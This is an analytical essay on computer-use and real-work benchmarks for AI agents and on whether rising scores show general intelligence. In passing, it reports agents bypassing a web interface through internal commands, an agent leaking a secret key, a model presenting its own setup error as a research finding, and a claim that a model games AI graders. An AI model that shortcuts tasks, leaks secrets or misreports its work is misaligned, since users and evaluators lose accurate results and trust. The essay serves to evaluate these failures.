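GPT-5.5 completed only one of the 38 tasks that take a person more than 137 minutes. If its chance of success had been 13% at every task length, it would have completed one or none of them only about 3% of the time, so its success rate probably does fall on longer tasks. Some of the decline comes from counting only full completions, because one mistake can rule out full completion and longer tasks usually offer more chances to make one. Partial scores stayed high on the longest tasks, which fits this explanation.

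Tasks can be difficult for reasons other than length. Only 11% of the tasks that should take a person less than half an hour were easy for the agents, defined as an average partial score above 0.7. In one task, the agent has to book a hotel room while an advertisement drifts around the screen. A person can close the advertisement easily, but an agent locates the close button from a screenshot, and the button has moved by the time the agent clicks.

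GPT-5.5 got full marks on the hotel task by searching the website's code, finding the internal commands behind the buttons and opening the checkout page directly. In 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the agents bypassed the visible interface in this or a similar way about a third of the time. An agent can also complete a task in a way the user would not be happy with. Sonnet 4.6 got full marks on a programming task even though it had uploaded a secret access key with the code. A separate safety check caught the leak but did not lower the score.

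Conversely, Opus 4.7 handled the visa application correctly but lost points because of a fault in the scoring script. According to the labels, a mismatch between the intended result and what the scorer or environment recorded may have affected 31% to 43% of runs, depending on the model. That share is high for a new benchmark and makes an outside audit, like those of the first OSWorld, worthwhile.

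### Human times but no human score

*OSWorld 2.0* gives human times but no human success rate, and even the times are rough. Two annotators each chose a range for every task, such as "10–30 min" or "2–5 hours", and the designers combined the midpoints by taking their geometric mean. If one annotator chose one to two hours and the other two to five, the task would count as:

> √(90 × 210) ≈ 137 minutes

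Two people worked through each task before release, and the designers removed tasks that remained infeasible or ambiguous. The tasks can therefore be done, but a skilled person's success rate on a first attempt could still be well below 100%. If a task had 27 checkpoints and a person had an independent 98% chance of passing each one, they would complete the whole task 58% of the time. On the first OSWorld, students failed about half of the tasks that took them longer than three minutes.

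No score on OSWorld 2.0 can therefore show that an agent has matched people. A skilled person would very probably beat Opus 4.8's 20.6% completion rate, but nobody has published a human figure to confirm it. Speed alone can't show parity either, because an agent can be fast and still fall short on the work. Astra took 40 minutes, less than half the human median, but missed more than a quarter of the points.

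### OS-Omni's comparison with people on six platforms

*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, does include human scores. It tests agents on Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web, with 48 tasks on each, plus 12 tasks that require moving work between a desktop computer and an Android phone. The human participants had basic software skills and had not seen the tasks before.

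| Platform | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 78.4% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Linux | 74.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% | 95.8% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 39.6% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 18.8% |
| Android | 72.6% | 81.3% | 77.1% | 66.7% |
| Web | 76.9% | 70.8% | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| Desktop and phone together | 83.3% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
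| Average of the seven rows | 77.3% | 68.5% | 66.1% | 58.6% |
| All 300 tasks weighted equally | 76.5% | 66.7% | 67.0% | 59.7% |

All these figures count only fully completed tasks. People did better overall, but the best agents beat them on Linux, Android and the web. With 48 tasks per platform, an agent's score is uncertain by roughly 12 points either way, so the agents' lead on Android could be due to chance. Argon's lead on Linux and the agents' deficits on macOS and iOS are too large to be explained by chance. The web tasks also run on Linux, so two of the three platforms where agents led use the operating system that OSWorld made standard for training and testing.

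The human figures seem to be averages of several attempts, because most of them don't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 48. The appendix on the human tests doesn't list the number of participants, so it's hard to judge how precise the figures are.

Shen and colleagues describe OS-Omni's tasks as long-horizon, but people needed only about 200 seconds on average. They compare this average with OSWorld's median of 112 seconds, though a few slow tasks can raise an average well above the median. OS-Omni's tasks are therefore much closer in length to those in the first OSWorld than to those in OSWorld 2.0, and its human scores are weak evidence of how well people do on workflows that take an hour or more.

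Some of the agents' mistakes on OS-Omni resemble those on OSWorld 2.0. One agent submitted the same bank transfer twice. A second made five travel bookings but duplicated one and left out another. The harness may have contributed, because by default it gave the agents only the current screenshot and their three most recent steps, while people could remember everything they had done, as on ARC-AGI-3.

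## 2024–2026: does closing the gap show general competence?

By autumn 2026, AI systems had passed the students' score on the first OSWorld and the average person's score on ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and probably ARC-AGI-3. Some people concluded that AGI had arrived, while others accepted the scores but rejected that conclusion. They disagree partly because they define AGI differently.

### Claims and definitions

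The most prominent claim came from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, when the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and he added that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first such model. The article's summary in Fortune reports that he called Astra "the start of the AGI era", which is firmer than what he said. Brockman had once expected AGI to arrive all at once but now thought it had come gradually. He emphasized computer use, saying that Astra could work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, often at superhuman speed.

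OpenAI's charter sets a harder test. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and filling in forms quickly is a small part of that work.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a November post on One Useful Thing, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick defines AGI more narrowly, as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He notes that this leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs. After trying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, he called it "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

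Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), ask whether an AI has the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult. They score ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-5 scored 57%. An average like this can hide a serious weakness. A model with full marks on nine abilities and no long-term memory would score 90%, but it could hardly hold a job that requires remembering the previous day's work.

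Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of companies' claims about language models, denies that scores like Astra's establish general intelligence. The Algorithmic Bridge argues that there is no AGI until AI has saturated every version of ARC-AGI, and perhaps not even then. It objects to economic definitions of AGI because a construction crane also does economically relevant work.

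According to the software vendor MindStudio, ARC Prize described Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result as a step change in interactive reasoning specifically, and cautioned that saturating the benchmark doesn't prove general intelligence.

### What ARC Prize's definition requires

When it launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, ARC Prize adopted Chollet's test for AGI, that no tasks remain that are easy for people and hard for AI. In other words:

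> AGI = AI can do every task that people find easy

One easy task that Astra fails would refute the claim that it is AGI, but no number of successes would prove the claim. The claim that Astra is not AGI is much harder to refute, because a sceptic can always expect the next version of the benchmark to contain such a task. The Algorithmic Bridge raised this worry in July, asking how many more versions designers could make.

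So far, the record supports ARC Prize's position. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, above every average human score. A month later, ARC-AGI-3 came out and no leading model scored above 0.5%. Declaring the gap closed in February would have been wrong by ARC Prize's definition. Applying that definition requires a continuing supply of new benchmark versions, because they are how one looks for counterexamples.

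This defence works only if people find the new tasks easy, and the evidence for that has weakened. Average human success was 64% on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and between 53% and 66% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 42% of attempts at the public ARC-AGI-3 games reached the end. Finishing a whole game is harder than solving one puzzle, so these figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a game that most people fail to finish in the time allowed isn't easy in the ordinary sense. If later versions stay hard for AI only by becoming hard for people too, they will no longer measure the gap in ARC Prize's definition.

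"Hard for AI" is no more fixed, since Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same games.

A stopping rule would make the position easier to test. ARC Prize could announce in advance that a task counts as easy only if, for example, 80% of untrained people complete it on their first attempt. It could also publish how many such tasks its designers discarded because AI already solved them. If the designers tried for a year and found no easy task that AI failed, it would be hard to maintain that a gap remained.

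Statistics can say how much such a result would prove. Suppose AI solves all *n* tasks in a random sample. The highest failure rate *p* still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Astra's 99.9% score implies that it finished nearly every level in the 55 semi-private games, so its failure rate on games of this kind is probably below about 5%. This estimate doesn't cover other kinds of tasks, where the next counterexample to general competence would appear.

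ARC-AGI-4 should help settle the matter. If most people can do its tasks and the best models can't, the claim that Astra was already AGI will look premature. If models score near the human level at launch, ARC Prize's designers are probably running out of counterexamples. But a low launch score might partly reflect the benchmark's design, as it did with ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles ARC Prize designed around weaknesses it had found in reasoning models.

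In September 2026, ARC Prize defined AGI differently, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition is more demanding because it includes skills that people find hard, such as surgery. Whether Astra was as efficient as a person on ARC-AGI-3 depends on whether one measures efficiency by actions or by cost.

### Do the gains carry over to unfamiliar tasks?

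A model with general ability should do well on tasks that no developer trained for. Tests with the private Witness games and the Duke team's harness gave mixed results. Models with similar OSWorld scores performed very differently on unfamiliar versions of Linux.

A more recent test from Epoch AI uses Slay the Spire, a strategy video game in which the player builds a deck of cards. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. The game is almost a decade old, so the models' training data includes a lot about it. Epoch AI therefore also tested them on the sequel, which came out in 2026.

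| Hardest difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | Top human players (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Slay the Spire | 17% of runs won | 85% |
| Slay the Spire 2 | 35% | 95% |

Astra did better on the sequel, but so did people, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier. Comparing the odds of winning (wins divided by losses) roughly corrects for this. The top players' odds rose about 3.4-fold from the first game to the second, and Astra's rose 2.6-fold. Astra may therefore have lost some of its skill on the less familiar game, but most of it seems to have carried over. The two games have much in common, so this only shows transfer between similar games.

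Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2's skills transfer further, to controlling robots. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the model improved substantially at this, even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, it scored 64.9% and beat most systems built to control robots. Astra scored 29.8% and Fable 5.1 scored 27.6%. If the claim about training is true, this is good evidence that Fable 5.2's abilities are general. But outsiders can't check what Anthropic counts as explicit training, and the training data could contain similar simulations. Astra's low score also shows that near-perfect play on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't guarantee competence in another unfamiliar environment.

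Mollick gave Fable 5.2 a small USB keyboard and asked for a game console. He knew of no public instructions for programming the device. The model learned how to control the lights and detect turns of the knob by studying two existing apps for the keyboard, then produced six games on its first try. Its ability to learn an unfamiliar device is impressive, but most of the work was coding, which developers train models to do.

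Stronger evidence would come from many private tests, run by people with no ties to AI companies and using formats introduced after a model's training had ended. Sceptics would have to concede part of their argument if new models improved about as much on these tests as on the well-known benchmarks. If models consistently improved only a little on the private tests, those who read ARC-AGI-3 scores as a sign of generality would have to explain why.

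### Real work with and without the context

In autumn 2025, two tests of professional work produced almost opposite results. OpenAI's GDPval covers tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compare each model's output with a professional's without knowing which is which. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching the professionals. In the Remote Labor Index, released that October, the best agent completed 2.5% of freelance projects to an acceptable standard.

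Part of the difference comes from what the tests supply. GDPval gives the model everything it needs, including the brief, the data and the format. Transformer notes that models did less well in occupations that require inferring what is left unstated or building up connections over time. The Remote Labor Index requires a whole project, such as a set of architectural drawings, and many of its projects involve files that must be consistent with each other.

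Later tests with more scattered information also produced low scores. In AA-Briefcase, models work on multi-week projects with thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the 91 tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports that agents succeeded on about one in four assignments that a Berkeley research centre collected from working professionals.

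SemiAnalysis, a research firm, released a test called GDPx in November with a default limit of eight hours per task. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports a best overall score of 12%, with nearly every model scoring zero in finance and law. One finance task involves searching about 2,000 files on a company takeover.

These percentages can't be compared directly, because the tests differ in length and in how much a model must get right to pass. But they show that a model can write a good report from a prepared brief and still be poor at finding out what the report should contain.

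### Epoch AI's trial on its own jobs

Epoch AI tested whether it could hand its own employees' work to a model. Anson Ho, one of its researchers, had tried this with his own job in February. AI failed all of his tasks, but he expected that to change by the end of the decade. Epoch AI describes the approach as choosing tasks that people do regularly, judging how well AI does them, and repeating the test as models improve.

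In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

Epoch AI graded the results with rubrics that list what it would expect of an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements, and that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of these results if a person had submitted it.

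The requirements that models met may have been the easier ones, so the 65% doesn't show that they can do two thirds of the work. In one research task, Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. A person unfamiliar with the setup could easily have believed it. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style to copy for a chart, but it included too much information, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple chart.

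Models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to design an informative experiment or interpret its results. According to Mantell and Stewart, open-weight models struggled even with the clearly defined tasks.

In November, Epoch AI tested six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met Epoch AI's employee standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led its general index of AI capabilities.

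OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra were more favourable. The company reported that the model scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, its internal test of longer assignments, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). These results are compatible, because a model can improve a good deal and still fall short of a fixed standard. Zvi suggests another reason for the difference in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In his view, the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants, and it is very good at producing what an AI grader will like. If he is right, tests that rely on AI graders will overstate its ability.

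The Epoch trial used eleven tasks from one research organisation, so it provides little evidence about office work elsewhere, let alone nursing or sales. It also differed from an ordinary job, where many first drafts need revision and a new employee would get comments and a chance to improve theirs.

Epoch AI also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing finished tasks helps identify what remains, but like ARC Prize's search for new puzzles, it means the set will always contain work that AI can't yet do. "No model met the standard" therefore understates progress unless one also counts the removed tasks.

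### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index has a larger sample and has shown much faster progress. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 freelance projects from 23 fields, worth over $140,000 in total. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, people compare each AI result with a paid professional's work, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

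Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026) gives the 10 November ranking. The project counts below are calculated from the percentages, and the last column shows Epoch AI's general capability index as of late October.

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | not listed in October |
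| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | 169 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 | 166 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 17.1% | 41 | 166 |

In July, the record was about 16% of freelance projects completed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1%, while Welingelichte Kringen gives 15.8%, or 38 projects. By then the best scores were 90.2% on OSWorld and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, so high scores on those benchmarks were compatible with failing about five in six freelance projects. Fable 5.2 then completed more than twice as many projects as Fable 5.1. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 and the first OSWorld were already too high to double.

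The Center for AI Safety says that the rate doubles every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year is consistent with that pace, at about four doublings, but the rate can double only once more, to about 83%. The remaining projects may also be harder. AI does best at sound effects, logos, reports and collecting data, and still has trouble with 3D models of houses that must look right from every side.

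The projects took people 29 hours on average. Their median price was $200 and their average price was over $580, so a few expensive projects account for much of the money. If AI mostly completes the cheap ones, its share of the total value is well below 41%. The index also leaves out conversations with clients and assignments that last for months.

These results matter more than any ARC score for judging AI against OpenAI's charter. Astra failed almost four fifths of the projects, so it did not outperform people even at most work of this kind. Fable 5.2 came much closer. Sceptics would find it hard to dismiss an automation rate well above 50% combined with similar results on jobs that involve clients and colleagues. If the rate stalls while ordinary benchmark scores keep rising, that would be a reason to doubt that AI will take over remote work soon.

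### Do scores on different benchmarks rise together?

If many benchmarks measure one underlying ability, a gain on ARC-AGI or OSWorld is a sign of gains elsewhere. The Epoch Capabilities Index rests on this idea. It gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, then looks for the values that best fit all the published scores:

> expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

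A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's Greg Burnham has found that one common factor accounts for much of the variation in scores. A smaller factor, which he jokingly called "Claudiness", distinguishes models that are good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics.

A common factor is less impressive than it sounds if it mainly reflects time, since newer models are better at almost everything. In this invented example, the correlation between the tests across all four models is 0.95:

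| Model | Year | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 20% | 30% |
| B | 2024 | 30% | 20% |
| C | 2026 | 80% | 90% |
| D | 2026 | 90% | 80% |

Within each year, however, the model that does better on one test does worse on the other. A buyer who knows that a model comes from 2026 can infer a lot about its scores, but can't use the scores on test 1 to choose between C and D.

Comparisons between models of similar age are therefore more revealing, but the evidence from them is mixed. Of the four models with an October index score, Opus 5.5 and Astra score higher than Fable 5.1 and Argon on both that index and the Remote Labor Index. A common ability would produce this pattern, but it would also occur by chance one time in six, and the gap between the pairs is small. Epoch AI also collects the Remote Labor Index results, and if it uses them in its own index, the two indexes agree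 partly because they share data.

Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* compares two models from the same month. Astra led by 5 points on ARC-AGI-2 and by 12 on a test of scientific work, while Fable led by almost 8 on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of very hard questions. The article concludes from the ARC-AGI-2 result that Astra would do better at uses that were rare or absent in its training. The two models tied at 65% on Epoch AI's work tasks, which doesn't support that conclusion.

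A better test would compare models with the same release date and general index score to see whether those with higher ARC-AGI or OSWorld scores do better on new work. If they do, these benchmarks measure something useful that the general index misses. Otherwise, a high score mainly shows that the model is recent.

### Why new versions last a shorter time

Each new version of ARC-AGI has held out for less time than the one before:

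| Version | Released | AI passes an average human figure | AI scores above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | after about 5 years | after about 6 years |
| OSWorld | April 2024 | after 18 to 22 months | after 27 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | after 9 to 11 months | after about 16 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | after about 5 months | after about 5 months, with the Provider Adapter |
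| OSWorld 2.0 | June 2026 | no human score | no published result |

The human figures are different kinds of measurement, and the one for ARC-AGI-3 is an estimate based on easier games. The ranges for OSWorld and ARC-AGI-2 depend on which claim or average one accepts.

The trend looks like accelerating general ability, but the life of a benchmark also depends on how far ahead of current models it starts:

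> life in years = (difficulty − capability of the best model at release) ÷ capability gained per year

If AI scores start 20 points below the human baseline and rise 10 points a year, a benchmark lasts two years. It lasts one year if progress doubles, or if progress stays the same but the designers manage an initial gap of only 10 points. A shorter life therefore doesn't by itself show that progress has sped up.

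The five years for ARC-AGI-1 also include a long period in which few companies were trying to solve it. ARC Prize launched its contest in June 2024, and o3-preview passed the average worker six months later. Measured from the contest's launch, ARC-AGI-1 lasted about as long as ARC-AGI-3. That measure probably understates how long ARC-AGI-1 lasted, because language models did very badly on the puzzles in the years before the contest, whether or not anyone was trying to solve them.

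Training models for a specific benchmark could make it obsolete sooner without improving their general ability. Hong and colleagues compare this to teaching a high-school student to the SAT, the American college entrance test. Models do get such practice. For example, o3-preview was trained on ARC puzzles. But practice on one kind of puzzle can also teach skills that are useful elsewhere.

AI companies could measure the effect of such practice by training two otherwise identical models, one with ARC-like and OSWorld-like practice material and one without, and publishing both models' scores. If the model without the practice did nearly as well, the faster rise in scores on recent benchmark versions would be good evidence of growing generality. If it fell far behind on the benchmarks but matched the other model on freelance projects, targeted training would explain most of the faster rise.
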